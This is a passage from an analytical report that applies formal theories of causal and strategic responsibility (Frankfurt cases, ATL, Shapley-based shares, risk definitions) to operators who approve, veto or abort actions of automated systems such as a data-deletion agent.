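The but-for test changes the approval to a refusal and recalculates. The override becomes 1 and the valve still closes, so the approval does not count as a cause. Karimian notes that this test fails under preemption, when one event causes a result before another can. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. The bottle would have broken without her throw, because Billy's stone would have hit it.

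Halpern and Pearl solve this by letting the investigator hold other variables at their actual values while changing the suspected cause. The override never fired, so its actual value is 0. If it stays at 0 and the operator refuses, the valve stays open. The approval therefore caused the closure, whether the override belongs to a person or a script. The supervisor's readiness to override did not cause the closure, because the operator's approval closed the valve without it.

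Holding the override at 0 after a refusal describes a situation that the real system would never allow. This is the formal equivalent of Frankfurt's argument that one can subtract Black from the story. Anyone who accepts his argument has a reason to accept this step, but someone who thinks that only the operator's real options matter has no such reason. The step also requires the modeller to give the override its own variable. If the only equation were "closed = 1", nothing the operator did would count as a cause.

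These are the verdicts when the operator approves:

| Account | Operator, if the supervisor can accept a refusal | Supervisor who planned to override | Operator, if the override is automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual responsibility | no | no | no |
| Seeing-to-it responsibility (Shi) | yes | no | no |
| Necessary element (Mu and Najib) | yes | yes | no |
| Structural cause (Halpern and Pearl) | yes | no | yes |

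Only the structural account gives a "yes" for the operator under both kinds of override, as Frankfurt's argument would suggest. But it identifies causes, which is not the same as holding people responsible. Suppose another operator hates the idea of closing the valve, has heard about the override, and clicks "yes" only because refusing seems pointless. The account gives the same answer for this operator, because the equations are the same.

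Frankfurt's replacement principle excuses people who did something *only because* they could not have done otherwise. Adapted to consequences, it could excuse the resigned operator but not the glad one. Applying it requires knowing why the operator approved, and none of the four accounts in the table includes that information. Karimian combines causal with strategic responsibility and shows that the two can lead to different verdicts, but even a combined notion could not distinguish these operators without information about their motives.

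Approving the closure may also differ morally from failing to veto it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Bob sees a robbery and decides not to bother calling the police, unaware that every phone in the city is dead. He seems responsible for not trying to call, but not for failing to call. Fischer and Ravizza once concluded that responsibility for an omission requires the ability to act, but responsibility for an action does not require the ability to refrain. On that view, a silent operator whose veto would have failed has a better excuse than one who clicked "yes". They later withdrew the claim. The formal accounts cannot express the distinction, because approval and veto rights produce trees and equations of the same form.

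### A sign that Black can trust

A dilemma associated with Widerker and Kane challenges Frankfurt's story itself. Black has to know when to intervene, so in some versions he watches for a prior sign of what Jones will decide. Cain (2014) describes the dilemma as the objection generally seen as most pressing for these versions. If the sign guarantees the decision, an earlier cause has already settled it, and those who think determinism rules out responsibility will not agree that Jones is responsible. If it does not, Jones can still decide against the theft after a reassuring sign has led Black to stand down, so Jones could have done otherwise.

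The dilemma has a simple counterpart in a game tree. Suppose a device at the waterworks predicts the operator's answer and enters an approval itself whenever it expects a refusal:

```
refusal predicted ──> device approves ─> Closed (harm)
approval predicted ─> operator ── approve ─> Closed (harm)
                          └────── refuse ──> Open (no harm)
```

If the prediction is infallible, the "refuse" branch disappears and the operator has no choice to be held responsible for. If it is fallible, the branch remains and leads to safety, so an operator who approves is counterfactually responsible. In both trees, the operator can prevent the harm whenever they have a real choice.

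Frankfurt's defenders have built examples that avoid the dilemma. Mele and Robb imagine a process in Jones's brain that will produce the decision at a certain moment unless Jones makes it on his own at that moment, so nobody has to predict his decision. Pereboom describes a taxpayer who could decide against tax evasion only if a strong moral reason first occurred to him. A device would intervene as soon as one did, but none does. In a waterworks version of Pereboom's example, an operator has to open a list of affected customers before refusing, but the system closes the valve as soon as anyone opens the list. The operator can choose whether to look, but every branch leads to harm, so again nobody is responsible under Shi's definitions.

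The original supervisor and script don't need a prediction either, because they respond to an actual refusal. The dilemma therefore doesn't affect the case of the glad operator.

### Responsible for approving, not for the result

In another reply, Naylor accepts that Jones could not have avoided the theft but argues that he is responsible because he could have avoided committing it *on his own*. If Jones had wavered, Black would have brought the theft about. Fischer objects that this alternative is too slight, because in it Jones does nothing and is merely Black's puppet.

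That objection has little force against the operator, for whom refusing is an ordinary action. A similar distinction applies in Locke's example, where a man wakes up in a locked room with someone he longs to see and gladly stays, unaware that he can't leave. One can hold him responsible for deciding to stay without holding him responsible for remaining in the room.

In a tree, this reply changes the statement for which the modeller seeks a responsible agent. The new statement, "the valve closed with the operator's approval", labels Closed but not Overridden or Open. The operator could have prevented this narrower result by refusing, and guaranteed it by approving. Under Shi's definitions, the operator is now responsible for it in both forms, even with the automatic script.

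Narrow descriptions can also produce unfair verdicts, as in Naumov and Tao's truck example. In the hospital case, the narrow description is relevant because knowingly authorising harm to a hospital is wrong in itself. An inquiry could therefore discipline the operator for the approval, but it could not use the same verdict to hold the operator responsible for the patients' injuries, which would have happened anyway.

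### What a paper right of refusal is worth

The formula ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩G¬closed is false whether the override comes from a supervisor or a script, so the operator's right of refusal does not protect the hospital. The formula for the pair, ⟨⟨operator, supervisor⟩⟩G¬closed, is true when the supervisor can accept a refusal and false when a script overrides it. In the first case, refusing could still protect the hospital, because a supervisor who planned to override may reconsider when faced with an actual refusal. If the supervisor overrides it anyway, the supervisor, not the operator, is responsible for the harm in both of Shi's forms.

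Against a script, a refusal keeps the operator from authorising the harm and leaves a record of the objection. It may also buy time. If the script waits ten minutes before closing the valve, and time in the model runs in minutes, this formula is true:

⟨⟨operator⟩⟩G[0,9]¬closed

The operator can guarantee that the valve stays open for the next nine minutes, and the hospital might fill its tanks in that time. A right to delay an action can therefore be valuable even when the operator cannot stop the action.

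A right that exists only on paper can also benefit the company that grants it. The log records that a human approved the closure, and a model that starts with the program's proposal leaves out the engineer who installed the script. If the company cites the approval as evidence of human control, an investigator should ask what would have happened after a refusal. The company can find out by testing a refusal on a valve that supplies nobody.

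## The icy junction: a stop that may fail

Suppose an operator's stop button works 99 times in 100. A machine begins a harmful action, the operator watches without pressing the button, and harm follows. Because the button might have failed, the operator had no strategy that guaranteed safety. Under the guarantee reading, the operator therefore could not have prevented the harm and is not counterfactually responsible. If the button never failed, the operator would be responsible for the same inaction. Real buttons sometimes fail because of ice, a worn part, a lost signal or a delay like the one in Tempe, so a strict modeller would excuse every operator who ignores one.

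The fixed-choice reading does not solve the problem. Its result depends on whether the button would have worked on that occasion, and if nobody pressed it, there is no way to tell from the record.

### Adding probabilities to ATL

Probabilistic ATL uses concurrent game structures in which the agents' joint choice fixes only how likely each next state is, not which one follows. Its formulas can then require a minimum probability:

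⟨⟨operator⟩⟩P≥0.99 G[0,k]¬harm

This means the operator has a strategy that gives at least a 99% chance of avoiding harm for the next k steps, whatever the other agents do. The formula is true for the operator with the 99% button, but false with 0.999 in place of 0.99.

An inquiry could hold operators responsible if they had a strategy that met a required probability of success, such as 95%. This would only move the jump to that threshold, so an operator whose button works 95 times in 100 would be responsible and one whose button works 94 times would not.

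Degrees of responsibility can have the same problem if they count people instead of probabilities. In *Quantified Group Responsibility in Multi-Agent Systems*, Yazdanpanah and Dastani imagine a congress of five Democrats, three Republicans and two Greens, in which each party votes as a bloc and a bill needs six votes. The Democrats can block the bill alone, so their degree of responsibility is 1. The Republicans and Greens can block it only together. The Republicans supply three of that group's five members, so their degree is 3/5, and the Greens' is 2/5. By the same method, an operator with a perfect stop has a degree of 1, but an operator whose stop works 99% of the time has a degree of 0, because the machine is then the only agent that can guarantee safety.

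### Two cars on ice

Mu and Najib define a degree that changes gradually with the probabilities. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a junction on a snowy road, and each can choose to brake. Even if it brakes, car 1 fails to stop with probability 0.2 and car 2 with probability 0.6. In their calculation, the cars crash unless one of them stops. Neither brakes, so they crash.

The calculation starts by fixing the actual choices of some of the cars. It assumes that any other car does whatever makes a crash least likely, which here means braking:

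| Cars held to "don't brake" | Cars that brake | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| both | none | 1 |
| car 1 | car 2 | 0.6 |
| car 2 | car 1 | 0.2 |
| none | both | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |

The Shapley value then divides the responsibility. Start with no choices fixed, so that both cars brake. Fix the cars' actual choices one at a time, and note how much each choice raises the probability of a crash. The size of the increase depends on which car comes first, so the Shapley value averages over all possible orders:

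| Order | Car 1 adds | Car 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| car 1, then car 2 | 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.40 |
| car 2, then car 1 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.80 | 0.2 − 0.12 = 0.08 |
| average | 0.64 | 0.24 |

Car 1 has the larger share because it had the better chance of stopping. The shares add up to 0.88, not 1, because a 12% risk of a crash would have remained even if both cars had braked, and neither share includes that risk. If both cars brake and crash anyway, all four probabilities in the first table are 0.12, so both shares are zero.

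The method can also reward neglect. If car 1 fails to stop with probability p and car 2 with probability q, the shares are:

```
car 1:  (1 − p)(1 + q) / 2
car 2:  (1 − q)(1 + p) / 2
```

Suppose car 1's owner lets its brakes wear out, so p rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Car 1's share falls from 0.64 to 0.32, while car 2's share rises from 0.24 to 0.32 although nothing about car 2 has changed. To avoid this, an investigator has to include the owner's maintenance decision as an earlier choice in the model.

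### A machine and an imperfect stop

The same formula applies to a machine that acts and an operator who does not stop it. The calculations for machines and operators in the rest of this section are this report's own. Suppose the stop works with probability r, and harm is certain if nobody uses it. The machine is then like a car with perfect brakes, because not acting always prevents the harm, and the operator is like a car that fails to stop with probability 1 − r.

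If both choices are fixed, the probability of harm is 1. If only the machine's choice to act is fixed, the operator uses the stop and the probability is 1 − r. If the machine's choice is not fixed, it refrains and the probability is 0.

| Order | Machine adds | Operator adds |
|---|---|---|
| machine, then operator | 1 − r | r |
| operator, then machine | 1 | 0 |
| average | 1 − r/2 | r/2 |

If the stop works 80% of the time, the operator's share is 0.4 and the machine's is 0.6. The next table compares these shares with two yes-or-no verdicts on the operator. The last column uses Mu and Najib's version of the necessary-element test from the discussion of Frankfurt.

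| Stop works with probability | Operator's share | Machine's share | Operator could have guaranteed safety | Operator's choice was a necessary element |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | no | no |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | no | yes |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | no | yes |
| 0.99 | 0.495 | 0.505 | no | yes |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes | yes |

Under the guarantee reading, the operator is responsible only if the stop is certain to work, whereas under the necessary-element test, the operator is responsible if it has any chance of working. Of the three measures, only the share distinguishes a stop that works 20% of the time from one that works 99% of the time.

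If the operator uses the stop and it fails, the operator's share is 0 and the machine's is 1 − r. If the stop works 80% of the time, the machine's share is 0.2. But the machine is not responsible under Mu and Najib's own yes-or-no definition, because the two agents' choices did not make the harm certain. An investigator who applies that definition before calculating shares would dismiss the machine too early.

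The formula also divides responsibility between Ana and Ben more fairly than Yazdanpanah and colleagues' Shapley calculation, which gave each of them half. Mu and Najib measure the effect of what each person actually did, so Ben, who did not press his button, bears the whole share and Ana none.

Mu and Najib also propose agents that subtract a multiple of their share of responsibility from their reward when they choose what to do. This creates an awkward incentive for a machine that expects its operator to let it run, because the penalty meant to deter it from acting shrinks as the stop becomes more reliable. The machine's share for acting falls from 1 with a useless stop to 0.5 with a perfect one, which halves the penalty.

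### Responsibility for taking a risk

A second approach holds agents responsible for the risk they create, whether or not the harm occurs. In *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*, Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026) compare it to endangerment offences, such as leaving a gun where a child can reach it. Under this approach, the grandfather in Muscoy would have been responsible even if no child had found his gun.

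They introduce two definitions with two examples. In the first, a patient has a 60% risk of dying without treatment, and a medical advice system must choose among three treatments that leave risks of 55%, 30% and 10%. In the second, a self-driving car on a motorway has a 0.001% risk of an accident and can keep its speed, speed up, or stop at a parking lot.

| Choice | Risk before | Risk after | Not the safest option | Raised the risk |
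|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 60% | 55% | yes | no |
| Treatment B | 60% | 30% | yes | no |
| Treatment C | 60% | 10% | no | no |
| Keep speed | 0.001% | 0.001% | yes | no |
| Speed up | 0.001% | 0.005% | yes | yes |
| Stop at parking lot | 0.001% | 0% | no | no |

Neither definition works well in both examples. If agents are responsible whenever they do not choose the safest option, the car is responsible merely for staying on the road. If they are responsible only for raising the risk, the system is not responsible for choosing treatment A, even though C would have saved far more patients.

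Both definitions also require the agent to have known which action would have achieved the lower risk, so an operator with good reason to think that a veto is broken has an excuse. For groups, every member must have known this. Gladyshev and colleagues consider it too weak to require only that the members could have worked it out by pooling their information.

Now suppose a machine announces an action that will cause harm unless something blocks it, and the operator has a weak veto that works only 20% of the time. The table compares four things an operator might do, including approving the action under an approval right that always works:

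| Operator's choice | Risk before | Risk after | Lowest available risk | Not the safest option | Raised the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| says nothing | 100% | 100% | 80% | yes | no |
| vetoes | 100% | 80% | 80% | no | no |
| gives up the veto in advance | 80% | 100% | 80% | yes | yes |
| approves, under an approval right | 0% | 100% | 0% | yes | yes |

An operator who lets the announcement pass does not choose the safest option, but does not raise the risk. An operator who gives up the veto in advance raises the risk if the machine was going to act and the operator would otherwise have used the veto. Under the guarantee reading, neither operator is responsible, because the veto might have failed.

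The two definitions also differ on silence and approval. The game trees for the coding agent could not express the intuition that authorising a deletion is worse than allowing it. The definition based on raising the risk can, because clicking "yes" takes the risk from 0% to 100%, while silence under a veto right leaves it at 100%. However, this difference depends on the "risk before", which the modeller enters separately from the risks of the available choices. If the modeller sets it to the risk in a world without the machine, the silent operator also counts as having let the risk rise.

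For vetoes, the safest-option definition fits better, because a veto is meant to reduce a danger that already exists. If raising the risk were the only test, no operator could be responsible for failing to use a veto. But under the safest-option definition, the verdict on an operator who doesn't use the veto is the same whether it works 1% or 99% of the time. Gladyshev and colleagues suggest a tolerance level that allows choices slightly riskier than the safest. A tolerance of 20 percentage points would excuse the silent operator here, but not one whose veto works 30% of the time. This tolerance is another fixed cut-off, and they note that legal rules on endangerment seldom specify one.

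As with the Patriot crew, the modeller also has to count the harm of unnecessary refusals, or the safest option may be to refuse everything.

The risk definitions look back one step. Gladyshev and colleagues explain that a modeller can extend them to any fixed number of steps, but their logic cannot express "at some earlier time". Shi's definition covers the whole path. An investigator who uses the risk definitions must therefore decide how far back to look for an operator who gave up a veto.

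### Three ways to measure the same plan

Mu and Oren measure three kinds of causal responsibility in *Measuring Responsibility in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) and *On Quantitative Analysis of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems* (2026). Active responsibility is a form of seeing to it, passive responsibility uses the fixed-choice reading, and contributive responsibility is a version of the necessary-element test.

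For each kind, they propose three measures:

- The proportional measure counts the possible courses of events that have the relevant property and divides by the total.
- The probabilistic measure adds up their probabilities instead of counting them.
- The entropy measure depends on how quickly their number grows as the courses of events become longer.

The first two give different results whenever some courses of events are much more likely than others. For example, after an operator presses stop, either the stop works and there is no harm, or it fails and there is harm. Counting the possibilities gives harm in half of them, whether the stop works 1% or 99% of the time. Weighting them by probability gives a 99% chance of harm in the first case and a 1% chance in the second.

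Mu and Oren introduce the entropy measure for tasks that continue indefinitely. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of reaching a desired state at each step. One task requires it to reach that state at every step, and an easier task requires this only once in every hundred steps. Over unlimited time, the probability of never failing falls to zero for both tasks, so the probabilistic measure gives them the same value. The entropy measure gives 0.5 for the first task and about 0.995 for the second, which reflects the difference in difficulty.

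Mu and Oren also tested the measures on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player cooperated with probability 0.75. The measures gave different results for the same behaviour, which Mu and Oren see as a reason to have all of them, but an inquiry would have to choose one to report a number. The probabilistic measure best suits the case of an operator who ignored a single stop button, because the reliability of the stop matters there rather than the long run.

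The choice between the guarantee and fixed-choice readings also remains. Mu, Najib and Oren add causal responsibility to probabilistic ATL in *Responsibility-aware Strategic Reasoning in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*. Gladyshev and colleagues point out that Mu, Najib and Oren use the fixed-choice reading for passive responsibility, whereas they themselves use the guarantee reading.

### What a share of 0.4 means

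Mu and Najib say they do not aim to formalise moral responsibility, so an operator with a share of 0.4 is not necessarily 40% to blame. Like the accounts applied to Frankfurt's case, their formula leaves out what the operator knew or wanted. A court that divided damages by these shares would have to consider knowledge and motive separately.

The number also depends on the assumption that agents try to avoid the harm whenever their actual choices are not fixed. If the machine is a fixed program that would have acted in any case, it has no choice to make, and the operator is the only agent. Using the stop would then have lowered the probability of harm from 1 to 1 − r, so the operator's share doubles from r/2 to r. For a stop that works 80% of the time, the share rises from 0.4 to 0.8, and nobody bears the remaining 0.2.

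The assumption that the operator is ideal matters just as much. In Anthropic's experiment, 13.6% of testers refused the dangerous command. If the modelled operator likewise used the 80% stop only 13.6% of the time, the operator's share would be about 0.05 instead of 0.4. This may predict operators' behaviour better, but it would reduce their responsibility because they are careless. Mu and Najib's assumption avoids this by comparing operators with the best they could have done, even though that standard is unrealistic for someone answering a sixtieth permission prompt.

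Adding an agent also changes the shares, even when the operator's conduct stays the same. Suppose the model begins when a company decides whether to deploy the machine, and not deploying it would have prevented the harm. The operator now adds r to the probability of harm only in the two of six possible orders where the operator comes last, so the operator's share is r/3. If the stop works 80% of the time, that share falls from 0.4 to about 0.27, and the company and the machine bear about 0.37 each.

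A narrower description of the harm can also raise the operator's share. The operator could have ruled out "harm that followed after the operator let the machine run" by pressing the button, whether or not the button worked, so the operator's share of it is 0.5 for every value of r. If the stop works 10% of the time, this is ten times the operator's share of the harm itself, which is 0.05.

This example contradicts a property that Mu and Najib claim for their measure. They state that an agent's share of a broad outcome is at least as large as its share of a narrower outcome that implies it, provided the broad outcome was avoidable. Their proof assumes that if the broad outcome is at least as probable as the narrower one for every group, each agent's share of it must be at least as large. But shares depend on the differences between those probabilities, and the differences can shrink even when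 the probabilities rise.

Other formulas might behave better, but researchers would still have to choose which properties matter most. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription*, Hiller, Israel and Heitzig (2021) tested probability-based measures of responsibility against a list of such properties. They arrived at two measures for groups, one that respects lower limits on the responsibility of individual members and one that respects upper limits. A designer comparing two versions of a stop can at least use the same formula, agents and description of harm for both, so that any change in the shares comes from the design.

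## One deletion agent under five authority designs

A designer can compare whole arrangements of authority before a system goes into service. Suppose a company wants an AI agent to delete old data from its servers. Some deletions would be wrongful because somebody still needs the data. Others are rightful and urgent, such as removing customers' passwords from a public folder, and must start within three time steps. The designer has to decide what authority to give the operator.

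The numbers in this model are hypothetical. The agent picks the data at step 0. A deletion becomes irreversible six steps after it starts, and a stop takes two steps to work. The operator is equally likely to notice at any step from 1 to 10, and responds in that step. At first, assume that an operator who notices always judges correctly.

### Counting preventions and delays

If the agent acts alone, nobody can stop a wrongful deletion. Under an approval right, nothing happens until the operator answers, so the operator can prevent the deletion in all 10 cases. Under a veto right with a three-step window, the deletion starts at the end of step 3 and nobody can stop it after that, so the operator has to notice by step 3, which happens in 3 of the 10 cases. Under an abort right, the deletion starts at once, and a stop pressed at step t takes effect at step t + 2. The stop must take effect by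 step 6, so the operator has to notice by step 4, which happens in 4 of the 10 cases.

In the fifth design, two operators must both approve a deletion. If the times at which they notice are independent, there are 100 equally likely combinations. The agent cannot delete anything without both approvals, so the operators can prevent a wrongful deletion in all 100.

Approval is slower for urgent deletions. A single operator has to notice by the end of step 3, which happens in 30% of cases. Two independent operators both notice by then in 9% of cases (0.3 × 0.3). In the other three designs, the deletion always starts by the end of step 3.

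| Design | Wrongful deletions prevented, out of 100 | Urgent deletions started in time, out of 100 | Urgent deletions late, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Approval | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Veto, three-step window | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| Abort | 40 | 100 | 0 |
| Approval by two people | 100 | 9 | 91 |

The 9 in the last row depends on how the two operators' attention is related. If they sit together and always notice the request at the same time, it rises to 30. If one operator receives the request only after the other has approved it, their delays add, and the figure falls to 3 because only the delays 1 and 1, 1 and 2, or 2 and 1 are short enough.

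On these measures, the abort right is at least as good as the veto right in every case, and better when the operator notices at step 4. Likewise, one approver is never worse than two. The designer can also combine rights, with a three-step veto window followed by an abort right. The deletion then starts at the end of step 3 and becomes irreversible at step 9, so the operator can stop it if they notice by step 7. This design prevents 70 wrongful deletions out of 100 and delays no urgent ones, so it is better than either veto or abort alone.

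More generally, the operator must notice by step w + d − s, where w is the length of the veto window, d is the time until a deletion becomes irreversible and s is the time a stop takes. Keeping deleted data recoverable for nine steps instead of six would raise the combined design to 100 out of 100. But if a court has ordered the company to destroy the data permanently, the longer recovery period is a harm that the table doesn't include.

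### Who can guarantee the result

Baier and colleagues assign forward responsibility to the smallest groups that can guarantee from the start that a harm will not happen. No group controls chance, so a group's strategy has to work no matter when the operators notice.

| Design | Groups that can guarantee no wrongful deletion | Groups that can guarantee an urgent deletion starts in time |
|---|---|---|
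| Agent alone | agent | agent |
| Approval | agent; operator | none |
| Veto, three-step window | agent | agent and operator together |
| Abort | agent | agent |
| Approval by two people | agent; either operator | none |

"None" means that even everyone acting together cannot guarantee a timely start, because an operator may notice too late. Better cooperation cannot solve this, so the designer has to change the operators' working conditions or the default.

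Requiring a guarantee hides differences of degree, as it did with the unreliable stop button. The middle column is the same for the agent alone, the veto and the abort, although these designs prevent 0, 30 and 40 wrongful deletions out of 100, so a designer also needs the counts.

Forward responsibility can also be applied to a company that sends each request to one of ten operators at random. Baier and colleagues describe ten marksmen, one of whom unknowingly has a live bullet. Only all ten together can guarantee that the prisoner survives. Likewise, only all ten operators together can guarantee that none of them approves a wrongful deletion. But unlike the marksmen, the operator who receives a request knows that the decision is theirs, and could then prevent the deletion alone.

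### Gaps and diffusion

Now suppose 100 wrongful deletions go through because the operators who could stop them do not. The next table applies counterfactual responsibility on the guarantee reading. It treats the deletion agent either as an agent with a choice or as a fixed program that picks the wrong data by chance.

| Design | Gaps, agent has a choice | Diffusion, agent has a choice | Gaps, fixed program | Diffusion, fixed program |
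|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Approval | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Veto, three-step window | 0 | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| Abort | 0 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Approval by two people | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

An agent with a choice is responsible for every wrongful deletion, because it could have left the data alone. There are therefore no responsibility gaps, but responsibility is diffused whenever an operator could also have stopped the deletion. If the agent is a fixed program, only the operators can be responsible, so a gap appears whenever the operator noticed too late.

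Late urgent deletions produce gaps under both treatments. In all 70 late cases under approval, the agent could not start without an answer, and the operator noticed too late to give one. The same is true of the 91 late cases with two approvers, since an operator who approved promptly could not approve for a colleague. Approval therefore closes the gaps for wrongful deletions but opens gaps for missed action, which a designer who counts only wrongful deletions will not see.

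### Anticipating responsibility

These tables evaluate designs, but people working under a design also have to choose what to do. De Giacomo and colleagues distinguish attributing responsibility after an event from anticipating it. An agent adopting a strategy anticipates responsibility if at least one possible behaviour of the environment would make the agent responsible.

They prove that an agent can always avoid anticipating inexcusable passive responsibility by choosing a "best-effort" strategy. A strategy is best-effort if no alternative is at least as good in every situation and better in some, and at least one such strategy always exists. In their example, a robot has to ensure that a plant gets water exactly once on a day when it may rain. Watering once in the morning and never watering are both best-effort strategies. Either may fail, but the robot would then have an excuse.

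Like the Patriot crew, an operator who has an approval right but cannot inspect the data may cause harm whether they approve or refuse. Approving and refusing are then both best-effort strategies, so the operator cannot use anticipation to choose between them.

*Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2024) extends anticipation to several values ranked by priority. It uses regret, which is how far a result falls short of the best the agent could have achieved given what the others did. A strategy minimises both of the paper's forms of responsibility exactly when it minimises regret and no other strategy dominates it. The operator who cannot inspect the data should refuse if the company ranks avoiding wrongful deletions above avoiding delays, and approve if the ranking is reversed.

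This ranking is strict in that no number of lower-ranked values can outweigh a single higher-ranked one. An operator who follows it would refuse every unclear request, however many urgent deletions this delayed. The designer can give the two values equal priority, but the method can't treat one as, say, three times as important as the other.

The designer is also an agent who chooses among strategies. Parker and colleagues define liability as inexcusable responsibility judged on all the values at once. Suppose the designer chose the abort right alone and the operator notices a wrongful deletion at step 6. The designer is liable, because the combined design would have left time to stop it and is never worse. A designer who chose the combined design is not liable for a wrongful deletion that the operator notices at step 9, because approval, which would have prevented it, delays urgent deletions.

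To hold an agent responsible for several failures together, Parker and colleagues also require that a single alternative would have avoided them all. Suppose a designer chose a five-step veto window without an abort right. One day, an urgent deletion starts late and a wrongful one goes through, and the operator notices each at step 8. Letting the agent act alone would have avoided the delay, and requiring approval would have avoided the wrongful deletion. But none of the five designs would have avoided both, so a critic cannot hold the designer responsible for both failures together by pointing to a different design for each one.

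### Whose job it was to answer

None of these methods accounts for whether it was anyone's job to answer a request. *Applying Strategic Reasoning for Accountability Ascription in Multiagent Teams* (Yazdanpanah, Stein and colleagues, 2021) uses ATL to define accountability for tasks. A team is accountable for an unfulfilled task if it received the task, was able to ensure the task's completion at some point afterwards, and contains no smaller team that meets the same conditions.

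Suppose the operator's task is to answer urgent requests within three steps. An operator who notices the request at step 2 but waits until step 5 to answer is accountable for the delay, but one who notices it at step 8 is not, because they were never able to answer in time. A company therefore cannot make operators accountable under this definition by writing an impossible task into their contracts.

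The definition also covers backup teams. In an example by Yazdanpanah and colleagues, three agents can deliver five, three and two units of vaccine, and a project needs six. The project manager gives the task to two teams, one made up of the agents with capacities five and three, and the other of those with capacities five and two. If nobody delivers, each team bears half the accountability and divides it equally among its members. The agent in both teams therefore bears one half, and the other two bear a quarter each.

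The deletion system could let either of two operators approve, so that each backs up the other. If each independently has a 30% chance of noticing within three steps, at least one notices in 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51% of cases. If both had to approve, both would have to notice, which happens in 9% of cases. If both notice in time but neither answers, each bears half the accountability for the delay. But either operator can now let a wrongful deletion through.

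### What a computer can check

The deletion model is small enough to work through by hand. For larger systems, a designer can use a model checker such as MCMAS, which is made for multiagent systems. A model checker tests whether a formula is true in a model. If the formula is false, the checker can produce a counterexample, a course of events that breaks the rule the formula states.

*Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* (2023) applies MCMAS to two teams of people and drones in a disaster area. The model has 11 agents, including the commanders, the drones, the planning software and the environment. A commander can ask for manual control of a drone, but the drone refuses if it is avoiding a collision or has a low battery. In another scenario, a senior commander has an approval right over a failing drone, which must ask for authorisation before it crashes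 into the team's own hangar instead of a public car park.

The formulas in that study combine CTL, a logic of branching time, with a logic of knowledge. CTL can express that a commander never takes control during an emergency manoeuvre, but not who has a strategy to prevent a crash. To compare authority designs by what operators can prevent, a designer would need ATL formulas. Yazdanpanah and colleagues note that existing model checkers can handle these.

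The computing time depends on how the designer describes the system. Shi proves that on an explicit game tree, this time is at most proportional to the number of points in the tree multiplied by the length of the formula. If chance counts as one more agent, the tree for the abort right has 33 points. These are the agent's fork, the outcome in which it leaves the data alone, the fork for chance, ten operator forks and twenty more outcomes. With two independent approvers who decide in turn, the tree has 503 points, and with five it has about 1.1 million.

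Designers can use a compact description instead of writing out such trees. The rule "the deletion happens if the agent requests it and everyone approves" takes one line for any number of people, while a full table of yes-or-no choices for 30 people has more than a billion rows. But a short description does not necessarily make the checking quick. Jiang and Naumov study compact descriptions of procedures in which every agent acts once, in a fixed order, and knows all earlier choices.

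To check that such a procedure has no responsibility gaps, one has to answer a question with three layers:

1. For every course of events that ends in harm,
2. is there an agent with an alternative action
3. such that, for all later choices by the others, the harm does not happen?

The pattern "for all, there is, for all" defines the problem class Π3. Checking for diffusion needs only two layers, "for all, there is", which define the class Π2. The check asks whether, for every harmful course of events and every alternative action by each of any two agents, there are later choices that would still lead to harm after at least one of these alternatives.

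Jiang and Naumov prove that checking for gaps is Π3-complete and checking for diffusion is Π2-complete. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Most computer scientists believe that no procedure can solve all large cases of either problem quickly. Particular cases may still be easy, as the deletion model is.

Checking for both properties together is only Π2-complete, so it is in general easier than checking for gaps alone. But a procedure passes the combined test only if exactly one agent is responsible for each harmful outcome. This rules out a second approver who could also have prevented the harm, even if the designer wants one as a safeguard.

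Anticipation can require even more computation. De Giacomo and colleagues consider inexcusable passive responsibility the most useful of their notions, but the time their method takes to check it can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the description, like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ for a description of length n.

A designer may also lack the facts needed for a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a backup works. *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues, 2023) extends ATL to allow further answers, including "unknown". The computation needed for checking grows only linearly with the number of possible answers. "Unknown" would be more useful to the designer than a "yes" based on a guess about the backup.

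These tools are not yet an established design practice. The drone study is a demonstration on a case study, presented as a step towards certifying such systems. Jiang and Naumov leave the design of procedures with fewer gaps and less diffusion to future research. Neither work shows that an organisation has used such a model to choose the authority arrangement of a system in service.

### Changing the assumptions

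The main reason for having a second approver is that the first can make mistakes. If operators always judge correctly, as assumed so far, a second one can only add delay. In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, however, only 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command. The next table applies that rate to the deletion model and still assumes that operators let all rightful deletions through.

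| Design | Prevented with correct judgement, out of 100 | Prevented at the testers' refusal rate, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0 | 0 |
| Approval | 100 | 13.6 |
| Veto, three-step window | 30 | 4.1 |
| Abort | 40 | 5.4 |
| Veto window, then abort | 70 | 9.5 |
| Approval by two people | 100 | 25.4 |

The last figure assumes that the two operators make mistakes independently. If both make the same mistake because of a misleading folder name, the second approver adds no protection and the figure falls to 13.6. The designer therefore has to state how the operators' errors are related, as well as how their attention is.

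Careless approval also changes which design is best. Suppose wrongful and urgent requests are equally common. If approvers judge correctly, approval prevents 30 more wrongful deletions than the combined design but delays 70 urgent ones, so it is the better choice if a wrongful deletion is more than 2.3 times as bad as a delay. If approvers refuse at the same rate as the testers, approval prevents only about 4 more, so a wrongful deletion would have to be about 17 times as bad. If urgent requests are ten times as common as wrongful ones, both thresholds are ten times as high.

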